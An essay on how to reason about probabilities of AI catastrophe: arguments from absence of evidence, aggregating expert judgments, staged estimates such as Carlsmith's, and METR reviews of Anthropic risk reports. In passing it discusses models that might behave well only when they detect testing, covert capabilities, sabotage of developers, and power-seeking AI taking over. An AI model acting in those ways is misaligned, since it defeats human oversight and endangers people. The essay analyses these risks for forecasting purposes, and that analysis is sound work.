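One objection is that this reasoning works in both directions. Someone could say that nobody has found a strong argument that humanity will survive advanced AI, so it probably won't. Eva and Hartmann accept that a person who counts only one of these failures is ignoring relevant evidence. If the search for strong arguments for survival had the same chances of success as the search for strong arguments for catastrophe, the two failures would cancel. A dozen weak arguments for survival would also cancel the dozen for catastrophe, and the woman would be back at 10%.

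Hanson thought claims that something exists are an exception, since the lack of any reason to believe in green goblins is enough to reject them. It seems simpler to say that goblins have a very low prior probability. That doesn't settle anything about AI, where the two sides disagree about the prior.

### A book that left a reader unconvinced

This problem came up after the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The blogger estimated a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI (AI with goals that conflict with people's) would kill or disempower everyone, and thought the book hadn't justified extreme pessimism. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares also work, responded with *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. He wrote that it was "insane" to criticise an idea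 because the evidence for it is inconclusive, since that is a fault in the evidence, not the idea.

A commenter asked what this could possibly mean. Harms answered with the example of a muddled argument, made before telescopes existed, that other planets have moons. A listener listing the arguments for and against might leave this one out as too weak. But they shouldn't list "lack of proof" as an argument against, because it describes the list of arguments and isn't itself an argument. If they thought the claim was 1% likely before hearing the argument and still do, they disbelieve it because their prior is low.

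The commenter replied that such a believer would only be lucky, since many equally plausible claims about the planets were false. This is correct but doesn't answer the point about the two columns. Harms changed the claim in the example to a "wild idea X", which might be true or false.

The commenter then made a better argument, that people who write a whole book about a claim would collect the best arguments for it. A reader who finds none of them convincing has therefore learned more than someone who has barely looked into the subject, and should count this against the claim. Harms agreed that missing evidence sometimes counts against a claim, but only if the claim predicts compelling evidence. If the book had claimed that its thesis was obvious, the lack of agreement would be a strong reason to disbelieve it. He thinks the thesis makes no such prediction, and MIRI expects people to find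 it hard to agree about the danger before the machines exist.

He also treated failed predictions separately. If an argument for doom had predicted that every AI the size of today's chatbots would be obviously sociopathic, the chatbots' good behaviour would count against that argument. Tuzet (2015) likewise distinguishes having no evidence from having a negative test result.

By this stage the two mostly agreed about the logic but disagreed about whether the figure should be closer to 0.60 or 0.90. For this one book, 0.90 seems closer. Harms describes it as a short introduction for the general public and says that reading it shouldn't make a non-expert as pessimistic as its authors. A book like that would leave a sceptic unconvinced of many true claims about difficult subjects.

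For the whole search, 0.90 is harder to defend. Nobody can observe the goals of a superintelligent system before someone builds one, so part of the evidence would be scarce even if the danger were real. But if training tends to produce systems with dangerous goals, experiments on weaker systems should show some sign of it, and more as the systems become more capable. So the excuse that strong evidence is scarce should weaken over time. Anyone who relies on it is also conceding that the strong arguments aren't available yet, and so has to accept that the published ones can't justify much confidence.

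Another commenter on *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* doubted that the book contained its authors' best case. He thought it explained why superintelligent AI might cause extinction but hardly tried to explain why this was almost certain, as the title says. He would have liked the introduction to admit that the full reasons wouldn't fit, and said that after years of curiosity he still didn't know what they were. If he is right about the book, an unconvinced reader has learned little about those reasons, but can't count them in its favour either.

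Harms's explanation is that the pessimists spent many years and huge effort looking for solutions and found none. This is also an inference from a failed search, so, as with the commenter's inference from an unconvincing book, we need to ask how likely the search was to fail even if a solution existed. The commenter who wanted the note observed that many able researchers know of no method they expect to work, yet are nowhere near 99% sure of catastrophe. Someone replied that those researchers put too much hope in things nobody has thought of yet. That criticism would be stronger if the search had already covered most of the possible methods, but there is little reason to think it has.

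## Agreeing on a conclusion while rejecting each other's reasons

Suppose three researchers have to report jointly on whether a new technology is dangerous. They know of two arguments that it is. Either one would prove it if it were sound, meaning that its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. Anna accepts only the first argument, Ben accepts only the second, and Carla accepts neither.

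| | First argument | Second argument | Is the technology dangerous? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anna | Accepts | Rejects | Yes |
| Ben | Rejects | Accepts | Yes |
| Carla | Rejects | Rejects | No |
| Majority | Rejects | Rejects | Yes |

Each of the three holds consistent views. But if they also agree that nothing else could make the technology dangerous, the majority's three answers can't all be right.

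In *National Mutual Insurance v. Tidewater Transfer* (1949), the US Supreme Court upheld a law that let residents of Washington, D.C., sue people from other states in federal court, although the relevant part of the Constitution mentions only citizens of states. Three justices thought Congress could pass the law under its power to govern the capital. Two rejected that argument but thought the capital counted as a state for this purpose. The other four rejected both arguments. The law survived by five votes to four, even though six justices rejected the first argument and seven rejected the second. Felix Frankfurter, who dissented, complained that minorities who disagreed with each other had together produced a result that majorities found insupportable.

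Lawyers call this the doctrinal paradox. In their usual example, a defendant owes damages only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge accepts both points, another accepts only that there was a contract, and a third accepts only that the defendant did what the supposed contract forbade. A majority accepts each point, but only one judge would make the defendant pay.

### Voting on premises and voting on conclusions

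A cleverer way of voting doesn't remove the problem. List and Pettit (2002) proved in *Aggregating sets of judgments* that no procedure for combining opinions on connected questions like these can do all of the following:

- It works whatever consistent opinions the members hold.
- It counts every member equally.
- It settles each question only from the members' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question.
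- It always gives the group a complete and consistent set of answers.

A group can avoid the problem by giving up one of these conditions. The researchers could vote on the two arguments and deduce the conclusion from the results. They would then report that the technology is safe. This gives up the third condition, because their answers about the conclusion no longer count. Or they could vote only on the conclusion and report that the technology is dangerous, without a collective view of why.

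The first condition can also be dropped if members' opinions fit a certain pattern. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, showed that majority voting is consistent when the members can be lined up so that, on every question, everyone who says yes stands on one side of everyone who says no. For example, if Anna accepted both arguments, Ben only the second and Carla neither, Ben would stand in the middle and the group would agree with him. The opinions in the table don't allow such a line, because the two arguments require Carla to stand between Anna and Ben, while the conclusion requires her to stand at one end. People who worry about AI would fit in a line if they differed only in how easily the same arguments convinced them, but many of them disagree about which arguments are good.

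Voting on the conclusion can go badly wrong in a large group. Suppose both arguments are unsound, and each of 101 members has a 60% chance of judging each argument correctly, independently of everyone else. If they vote on each argument separately, there is about a 96% chance that they reject both. But a member gets the conclusion right only by rejecting both arguments, and the chance of that is 36% (0.6²). About 64% of members will accept the conclusion, so a vote on it almost always gives the wrong answer.

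As the number of arguments for a conclusion grows, a majority can more easily accept the conclusion even though most members reject each argument. If each member has an independent 10% chance of wrongly accepting each of twelve unsound arguments, about nine in ten members will reject any given argument. Yet 1 − 0.9¹², or 72%, will accept at least one and so accept the conclusion. A large majority may therefore believe a claim with many arguments behind it only because each person had many chances to make a mistake.

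Voting on the arguments has a different fault. Suppose every member thinks each of two independent arguments has a 40% chance of being sound. They will all vote against both, and the group will have to reject the conclusion. But by their own figures, the chance that at least one is sound is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. Voting treats any probability below 50% as zero, which matters a great deal when people think a danger could arise in several ways, each fairly unlikely. It also ignores any reasons members have that were not put to the vote. A panel on AI risk would do better to ask its members how likely the conclusion is to be true and each argument to be sound.

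### Two doctors and a coin

If people reach the same conclusion for different reasons, that can be a sign that the conclusion is right, because they probably haven't copied one another and a mistake in one person's reasoning needn't affect another's. *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) proposes a simple rule for how much more confident they should become.

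Easwaran and colleagues use an example from the philosopher David Christensen. A doctor calculates the dose of a drug and is 97% confident that she has it right. She asks an equally qualified colleague to calculate it independently, and the colleague arrives at the same dose with 96% confidence. If the doctor averaged the two figures, she would become slightly less confident, which seems absurd, because the colleague's result supports hers. Easwaran and colleagues would have her multiply the odds instead. Her odds are about 32 to 1 and the colleague's are 24 to 1, so the result is about 776 to 1, or 99.9%. They call it synergy when people who learn each other's probabilities end up more confident than any of them was before.

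The rule has a natural justification when people have separate evidence. Suppose a coin comes up heads either three-quarters or one-quarter of the time, and the two possibilities start out equally likely. One person sees two heads and becomes 90% confident that the coin favours heads. Another sees one tail and becomes 25% confident. Their odds are 9 and 1/3, which multiply to 3, or 75%. Someone who had seen all three tosses would also be 75% confident, whereas averaging the two probabilities gives 57.5%. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) builds on a proof by the philosopher Franz Dietrich that, for opinions about objective chances like this one, the rule in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own. It also argues that laypeople can sometimes use the rule when experts disagree.

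Applied carelessly to AI, the rule would give silly answers. If two experts each put the risk of catastrophe at 10%, multiplying their odds of 1/9 gives 1/81, or about 1.2%. The simple form of the rule treats anything below 50% as evidence against a claim. But suppose both experts would have said 1% before they looked into the subject. Each has then found evidence with a likelihood ratio of 11, and someone who had both sets of evidence, if they were independent, should reach about 55%. The correction is to divide out the prior that they share, so that it counts only once:

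new odds = first expert's odds × second expert's odds ÷ prior odds.

If the shared prior was 5% instead of 1%, the combined probability is 19%. If it was 10%, neither expert has found evidence that changes the forecast, so the combined probability stays at 10%. Two reports of 10% can therefore justify almost any figure from about 1% upwards, depending on the experts' prior. Easwaran and colleagues offer the simple rule only as a shortcut, and they adapt it for people who share background knowledge. Nobody knows what prior AI forecasters share, if they share one.

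### When the experts criticise each other

Anna and Ben each also say that the other's argument fails, whereas Christensen's two doctors never comment on each other's arithmetic.

Suppose an outsider initially gives each of the two arguments a 30% chance of being sound, independently of the other. If the technology is dangerous if and only if at least one argument is sound, the chance that it is dangerous is 1 − 0.7², or 51%. She expects each researcher to judge any argument correctly 80% of the time, whether or not it is sound. The table gives the chance of danger after she hears from them.

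| Who has spoken | If she hears only their conclusions | If she also hears their verdicts on each argument |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 51% | 51% |
| Anna and Ben | 86% | 51% |
| Anna, Ben and Carla | 56% | 18% |

If Anna and Ben report only that the technology is dangerous, the outsider should become much more worried. Once she learns their reasons, she should return to her original estimate. Anna's approval multiplies the odds that the first argument is sound by four, but Ben's rejection divides them by four. Ben's approval and Anna's rejection cancel in the same way for the second argument. If Carla then rejects both arguments, the outsider's estimate should fall to 18%, even though two of the three experts still say that the technology is dangerous.

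This result assumes that the experts are as good at rejecting arguments as at accepting them, which may be wrong. People often dismiss work outside their own specialty without having understood it. If an expert accepts half of all sound arguments and only a tenth of unsound ones, a rejection is much weaker evidence than an acceptance. After hearing Anna's and Ben's verdicts, the outsider should then think there is about a 79% chance of danger. If instead Ben had never looked at the first argument, nor Anna at the second, there would be no rejections to count, and at the original 80% accuracy their agreement would raise the outsider's estimate to 86%.

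It matters whether people who expect an AI catastrophe reject one another's arguments or merely don't use them. A researcher who works on deceptive behaviour in trained models may talk about nothing else because that is what she knows, even if she thinks an arms race between companies is just as dangerous. In that case, her silence about arms races isn't evidence against that argument. But some people do say that other arguments for their own conclusion are mistaken, and a listener can't fairly count their support for the conclusion while ignoring their criticism. If a survey asks experts only how likely a catastrophe is, its readers can't tell which arguments the experts reject.

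Anna and Ben should also revise their own views when they compare notes. Suppose Anna gives her favourite argument an 80% chance of being sound and the other 20%, and Ben does the opposite. Each is then 84% confident that the technology is dangerous. On the equal weight view, which Adam Elga defended in 2007, someone who disagrees with an equally good judge should give that judge's opinion the same weight as their own. Anna and Ben would then give both arguments 50%, and their confidence in the danger would fall to 75%, even though they had started with exactly the same confidence in it. This is the reverse of what happened to the two doctors.

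Other philosophers, including Thomas Kelly, have defended a more steadfast response, in which Anna can reasonably keep her opinion when an equally good judge disagrees. She may have assessed the first argument correctly when Ben didn't. But this is little help to an outsider, who can't tell which of them assessed it correctly.

Anna might also stop regarding Ben as an equally good judge. Elga thought this was common in disputes about politics and morals, where each opponent believes the other is wrong about dozens of related matters. Anna could then ignore Ben's criticism of her argument. But if she thinks he is bad at judging arguments about this technology, his belief that it is dangerous should carry little weight with her. Similarly, someone who says that the rest of the movement reasons badly about AI has little reason to treat the movement's size as evidence of danger.

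### Enough agreement to act on

Groups often need to decide what to do before they can settle why. In the 1990s, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that law depends heavily on what he called incompletely theorized agreements. People who will never agree about the purpose of free speech can still agree that the government may not ban a particular newspaper, and judges can decide a case on narrow grounds without settling the underlying philosophy. Sunstein thought such agreements let people with deep disagreements live together and respect one another, and that judges have too little time to work out a general theory. The philosopher Jacques Maritain reported that participants in an international discussion of human rights after the Second World War said they agreed about the rights, provided nobody asked them why.

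That works because Anna and Ben only have to agree on what to do. If both want to delay the technology for six months, they can vote together without accepting each other's arguments. The delay may also be sensible even if danger is fairly unlikely. If a 5% chance of danger is enough to justify it, for example, then the outsider who ended at 18% after hearing all three researchers should support it too, although she thinks the technology is probably safe. Other voters may support the delay in exchange for something else they want. A unanimous vote for the delay could therefore be right without being evidence that the technology is dangerous.

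Such a vote, or the signatures on a joint statement, may therefore not be good evidence of danger, depending on what the signers agreed to. Signatures on a statement that AI could cause a catastrophe at least show what the signers believe. It is harder to infer their beliefs from a call for independent testing, because people sign such calls for many reasons.

This kind of agreement may also last only until someone works out the details. Two people may both want governments to act against an AI catastrophe but have different catastrophes in mind. One may fear that terrorists will get hold of a powerful model, and want companies to restrict access to their models. The other may fear that a single company or government will control such a model, and want more people to have access to it. They can campaign together for "action on AI risk", but a law that satisfied one might make the other's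 catastrophe more likely.

### Low risk for different reasons

People can also agree for different reasons that a danger is small. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued that misalignment in the models it had as of July posed little risk of catastrophic harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk. But they thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or the training meant to give the models good values. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect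 a higher risk.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its case into eight claims, so a reader can accept some and reject others. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The third is that they are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects all their behaviour and that nobody has noticed. Anthropic supports the third claim with four narrower ones. In two of these it judges such misalignment unlikely, and in the other two only "somewhat unlikely". The third claim is stronger than any of the four, so it depends on their combined support. The four may overlap, because earlier models and the latest ones might both behave well in tests if they could tell that people were testing them. Anthropic lists this awareness among the limitations of its case.

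The review provides some support beyond Anthropic's own word, because METR was willing to criticise the company's reasons and was free to reach a different verdict. But Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so their review isn't a second measurement, and they described it as relatively lightweight. If the report was wrong about what the models could do, the reviewers could easily have made the same mistake. Anthropic could veto publication, but the reviewers say that it removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

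METR had earlier taken a similar position in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It agreed that two earlier models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed little risk. It based that conclusion partly on the models' limited abilities and disputed how much Anthropic's tests could establish.

The difference in reasons hardly matters while everyone is assessing the same models, but it matters once the models improve. Suppose two reviewers each think there is a 0.5% chance that a model will cause a catastrophe. The first thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is capable of it and a 1% chance that a capable model would attempt it and get past the safeguards. The second puts these chances at 2% and 25%. Both then agree that a newer model is 90% likely to be capable. If neither changes any other opinion, the first reviewer's estimate rises to 0.9% and the second's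 to 22.5%. These figures are invented and don't represent Anthropic or METR, but they show that a record of only the shared 0.5% estimate would give no warning of the later disagreement.

Capabilities did rise quickly after July. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have been growing 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in July and two more by October. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR found the faster progress on well-specified tasks, so the finding doesn't directly measure how well a model could sabotage its developer or hide what it was doing. But it is a good reason to reassess October's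 models instead of relying on July's reassurance. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that the pace of progress determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase.

METR responded in much the same way to another of Anthropic's conclusions, about the risks of AI that automates AI research. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about these risks. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said they might plausibly have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

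Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasons either. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers say that they could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. That may be a good reason, but readers get the conclusions with only part of the evidence, so they will find it hard to judge for themselves when those conclusions no longer hold.

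## Different routes to the same catastrophe

People who give different reasons for expecting a catastrophe may be offering different evidence for it or describing different routes to it. For example, if an inspector rated an old bridge poor and another bridge of the same design has collapsed, those facts are evidence that the old bridge will fall. A flood, an overloaded lorry and a rusting cable are routes, because any of them could bring it down.

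Independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, whereas routes combine through the chance that none of them happens. For any number of independent routes, the chance of catastrophe is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…,

where each p is the chance that one route alone would be enough.

If the inspector mixed up two bridges, the rating isn't evidence about this bridge, but the bridge is no safer than it was. A ban on lorries would make the bridge a little safer without changing the rating. Listing the ways the bridge could collapse may also add no new information. Someone who started from how often similar bridges collapse has already counted floods and lorries, because those destroyed the other bridges. They should raise their estimate only for a cause that is missing from the record or more likely for this bridge than for most.

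A route to catastrophe with six steps, each 80% likely given the earlier ones, has a 26% chance (0.8⁶). Three independent routes of this kind would give a 60% chance of catastrophe. But if the three share their first five steps and only their last steps are independent, the total is 0.8⁵ × (1 − 0.2³), or 33%. Many AI takeover scenarios are closer to the second case. They differ about how AI takes over, but they all require people to build very capable systems whose goals conflict with ours.

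Action against one route can also change the probability of another. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that restricting access to powerful models may reduce some risks but increase the risk that a few people gain too much power. Suppose a restriction cuts the chance of catastrophic misuse from 10% to 4% but raises the chance of a disastrous concentration of power from 5% to 12%. If the routes are otherwise independent, the chance of at least one of these outcomes rises from 14.5% to 15.5%.

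### Rival accounts of one world

The formula for independent routes goes wrong when the arguments are rival accounts of the same thing. One person may think training gives AI systems lasting goals that nobody intended. Another thinks it gives them the goals their developers intended, so the danger comes from the developers. A third thinks the systems will have no lasting goals, and worries that people will depend on machines that make huge mistakes. At most one of them is right about any particular system.

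The correct method is to multiply the chance of catastrophe under each account by a weight, the probability that the account is true, then add the results. The weights must add up to 1, so some weight has to go to the possibility that every account is wrong.

| Account | Weight | Chance of catastrophe if it is true | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unintended goals | 0.2 | 50% | 10% |
| Intended goals | 0.3 | 20% | 6% |
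| No lasting goals | 0.2 | 30% | 6% |
| None of these | 0.3 | 1% | 0.3% |
| Total | 1 | | about 22% |

The formula for independent routes turns 50%, 20% and 30% into 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 72%, but using it here treats all three accounts as true at once. A weighted average can never be higher than its highest entry, here 50%, however many accounts it includes.

The last row is the hardest to fill in because it concerns a world that nobody has described. The next table varies both figures in that row and keeps the other three accounts in the same proportions.

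| Weight on "none of these" | Total if catastrophe is then 1% likely | If 10% likely | If 30% likely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 28% | 29% | 31% |
| 0.3 | 22% | 25% | 31% |
| 0.6 | 13% | 19% | 31% |
| 0.9 | 4% | 12% | 30% |

In the left-hand column, the total falls from 28% to 4% as the reader becomes less sure that anybody understands AI. The right-hand column barely changes because the three accounts average about 31%. Two people can therefore agree about every proposed account and still disagree widely about the probability of catastrophe, if only one of them thinks an unforeseen future would probably be safe.

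### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, applied the same method to a single argument. If a scientific report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, that is the chance if the report's argument is sound. The chance a reader should use is

(chance if sound × chance that it is sound) + (chance if flawed × chance that it is flawed).

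In their example, the report's argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The total chance of disaster is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. If the disaster did occur, the most likely explanation would be that the report's argument was flawed.

One in a thousand is a modest estimate of the flaw rate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers got as much scrutiny as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers never need retracting. They also describe a safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States. Physicists put the risk that it would create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole planet into more of itself, below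 two in a billion per year. Their calculation had about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%.

The collider's safety case had a gap. It relied partly on the fact that natural collisions in space hadn't destroyed the Earth, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this after the collider had run for five years. When they corrected the calculation, the estimated risk was still extremely small.

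Ord and colleagues think this correction matters little for moderate estimates, where it might change 10% to 10.001%. That is true if the argument is as reliable as a good physics calculation, but few arguments about AI are. If an argument for a 10% risk has a 50% chance of being flawed, someone who would otherwise put the risk at 1% gets a combined estimate of 5.5%, and someone who would otherwise put it at 30% gets 20%.

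For very high estimates, the correction usually lowers the figure. If someone's argument implies a 99% chance of catastrophe, but they think the argument has an 80% chance of being sound and would otherwise put the risk at 10%, their estimate should be about 81%. It can stay near 99% only if they are almost certain the argument is sound or would think catastrophe almost certain without it.

### Carlsmith's six steps

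The best-known staged estimate of AI risk is the report that Barnett considered answering. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gave a probability for each of six steps, assuming that the earlier ones had happened. Nate Soares gave his own figures for the same steps in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares |
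| --- | --- | --- |
| People can affordably build AI that makes plans, understands power and outperforms the best humans at tasks such as science or strategy | 65% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 100% |
| Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive systems that would | 40% | 90% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
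| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| All six | about 5% | about 69% |

Carlsmith thought he would add a percentage point or two to his estimate for catastrophes that skip one of the steps. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He didn't put much trust in the numbers. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and using low and high figures for the steps gave totals from about 1% to 40%. He also felt that the whole scenario was very specific, and that such specific pictures of the future are usually wrong.

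The table shows where the two men disagree, which is useful even to someone who distrusts both totals. Most of the gap comes from the third and fifth steps. If Soares adopted Carlsmith's figures for those two steps alone, his total would fall from 69% to 13%. Their written exchange fits this. Soares expected people to fail at alignment in the short time available and to waste any warning they got, as he thought they had wasted the warning from Covid. Carlsmith expected years of practice with weaker systems, and thought an AI attack that killed 50 million people would bring research bans and intense international cooperation.

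The first two steps look much more likely now than they did in 2021. A reader who treats them as certain and keeps Carlsmith's other figures gets a probability of about 10%.

### Whether splitting a forecast makes it too low

Yudkowsky thinks estimates like Carlsmith's are too low because the people who make them commit what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates it with a forecast by Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican candidate for president. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, and so no more than about 2% overall. By late March, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied that Trump had a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put his chance at 75%.

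Yudkowsky's explanation has three main parts:

- People don't change their minds enough when they imagine the earlier stages having happened. A candidate who has won four times is probably stronger than they thought.
- People overlook ways of reaching the outcome that skip a stage. Trump won enough delegates to make the sixth stage, a fight at the party convention, unnecessary.
- People avoid probabilities near 0 or 1, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by listing enough stages.

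A forum commenter illustrated the first problem with a jar of jelly beans that are all red, all green or all blue. The chance of drawing 100 blue beans in a row is one in three, because the first bean settles the colour of the rest. Multiplying one-third by itself 100 times would wrongly put that chance near zero.

Multiplying conditional probabilities is a rule of arithmetic and can't be a fallacy, so Yudkowsky went too far when he concluded that nobody should use the method. The errors come from the figures people supply. Trump's nomination is also a single case, and it became a well-known example because the forecast looked so bad afterwards.

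Yudkowsky's other example was a staged estimate of the chance that future doctors could revive people frozen after death. Its author replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps, and could find only one plausible route to revival. He added that businesses successfully use staged estimates to predict how many website visitors will buy something. But a business can count how many visitors reach each page, while nobody has a count of civilisations that built powerful AI, so the success of these business estimates is weak evidence about Carlsmith's steps.

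People make the opposite mistake too. In a 1974 text quoted on the website Farnam Street, Daniel Kahneman reported that people tend to overestimate the chance that several things will all happen, and to underestimate the chance that at least one of them will. They start from the probability of a single event and don't adjust it enough. So people may overestimate the probability of a six-step story if they judge it as a whole, and underestimate it if they put a cautious figure on each step.

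Soares objected that Carlsmith's estimate could depend on how many steps he split the argument into. If people choose figures around 50% for each step to look reasonable, six steps will give about 1.6% and three will give 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% lies between them. The number of steps made a smaller difference in Soares's own quick estimates, which came to 77% with three steps and 69% with all six.

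Carlsmith's three-step version gave almost the same answer as his six-step version, but this is only weak evidence against the charge, because he had tried to keep the versions consistent. His main reply was that some claims really are conjunctive. If someone predicts that a man will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating him, it is right to multiply small probabilities. Carlsmith thought an argument should be divided where it naturally divides, with any common cause made a separate step. He also thought the scenarios his six steps left out made up much less than half of the risk from power-seeking AI.

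In *epistemic advantages of working as a moderate*, a later forum discussion, Yudkowsky mocked Carlsmith for giving only an 80% chance that anyone would try to build AI agents. A commenter pointed out that the 80% was the probability of strong incentives to build a narrower class of systems. The commenter still thought Carlsmith had committed the fallacy, because AI could take over even without such incentives.

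### Five stages and 2.6%

The dispute came up again over the 2.6% estimate by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog. He gave a 90% chance that people will build AI able to seize power, 30% that ordinary training fails to align it, 30% that better methods also fail, 40% that people don't stop it after a near miss, and 80% that it could defeat humanity. He knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and said he had made each figure conditional on the earlier ones.

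Harms answered that saying so doesn't guarantee success. The second and third stages are a good place to check, because if ordinary training fails, alignment is probably harder than people had hoped. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and each approach fails 10% of the time if it is easy and 50% of the time if it is hard. Ordinary training then fails 30% of the time overall, as the blogger says. But once it has failed, the chance that alignment is hard rises to five in six, and the chance that better methods also fail rises to 43%. This raises the total from 2.6% to 3.7%.

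Even if better methods failed every time ordinary training did, the total probability of catastrophe would be only 8.6%. So a mistake about how those two stages are related can't explain most of the difference between the blogger's estimate and that of someone who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain. The two must also disagree about how hard alignment is, or whether people would react to a near miss.

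Harms also listed routes that the five stages leave out, such as people gradually losing influence as they compete with AI, and someone using an obedient AI to kill everybody. The blogger counts misuse in a separate estimate of 8%. If the two estimates don't overlap, his total is closer to 11%, so quoting the 2.6% as his view of AI risk would be misleading.

Splitting a forecast into stages can also make danger look larger. Harms imagined someone who says that humanity must survive superintelligence every year for a century, starting in 2026, and who gives each year a modest-sounding 99% chance of survival. Together, those figures imply a 63% chance of extinction. One could object that the years aren't independent, since a century of safe machines would be a good reason to expect another safe year. That objection is Yudkowsky's first point, used here in defence of optimism.

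### What has to go right

Soares thinks the chance of ruin within our lifetimes is above 90% because so many things must go right to avoid it, though he says people often imagine him predicting a narrow, unlucky path to disaster. To avoid ruin, there must be a safe way to use early AI to prevent disaster, and an organisation with enough time to carry it out. Researchers must solve the technical problems before anyone releases a dangerous system. The people in charge must notice warnings and be able to tell a real solution from a fake one. On this view, ruin is disjunctive, meaning that any one of these failures is enough to cause it.

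In his comments on Carlsmith, Soares gave an example with figures that he said weren't his own. In it, humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare (50%), the alignment problem is fairly easy (75%) and the research culture is competent (60%). Multiplying these probabilities gives a 22.5% chance of survival.

Carlsmith replied that this depends on the claim that humanity needs all three. People might survive with less than 20 years, for example, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. If survival is certain with all three and has a 20% chance otherwise, the overall chance of survival rises from 22.5% to 38%.

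Soares accepts that the conditions on his list are correlated, so survival is more likely than multiplying their probabilities would suggest. A world competent enough to solve one of these problems would be better at solving the others. He doesn't find this very reassuring, because he sees little sign of such competence. A reader noticed that the list assumes an AI with the wrong goals would defeat humanity. The catastrophe requires this step, which is easy to miss when ruin is presented as something any one of several failures could cause.

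A case for catastrophe can offer several routes through one step and still need every other step to hold. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) argues that AI could quickly outperform people at science and engineering because any of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, would be enough. That may make this step nearly certain. But if all the other steps together have only a 10% chance, adding more advantages at this step can't raise the probability that every step holds above 10%.

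Arguments that list many routes to catastrophe can commit a reverse version of the multiple-stage fallacy. *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, a short forum post, argues that slightly overestimating the probability of each route can greatly overstate the total. For example, ten independent routes with a 2% chance each give a combined chance of about 18%, but estimating each at 5% gives about 40%. The post adds that people rarely do this calculation and instead just say that the case is disjunctive, so nobody can check their figures.

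The risk is the same whether a forecaster lists the things that must go wrong or the things that must go right. Only the events to estimate change, so a forecaster could make both lists and compare the results. Someone who gets a 5% chance of catastrophe from one list and a 22.5% chance of survival from the other has contradicted themselves, probably in the steps where they chose a middling figure without much thought.

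### Danger whichever premise is true

Incompatible premises strengthen a case when together they cover the possibilities and the conclusion follows from each. Ord and colleagues found an example in a safety study of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. The study first argued that any tiny black holes the collider made would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they probably couldn't lose their electric charge, and the collider would then be no more dangerous than the natural collisions that the Earth has survived. If they also lost their charge, either they would grow too slowly to threaten the Earth, or black holes like them would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The first argument assumes that black holes evaporate and the last assumes that they don't, but this doesn't weaken the case because the last is only needed if the first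 is wrong.

A case for danger can work the same way. Some researchers expect today's language models to develop into AGI, while others think it will take a different kind of algorithm. If one group is right, and the risk is 30% on the first view and 20% on the second, the overall risk must be between 20% and 30%. Proof that language models have reached their limit would only lower it to 20%. But each figure needs its own argument. Evidence that language models deceive their testers, for instance, may have little bearing on a system that works quite differently.

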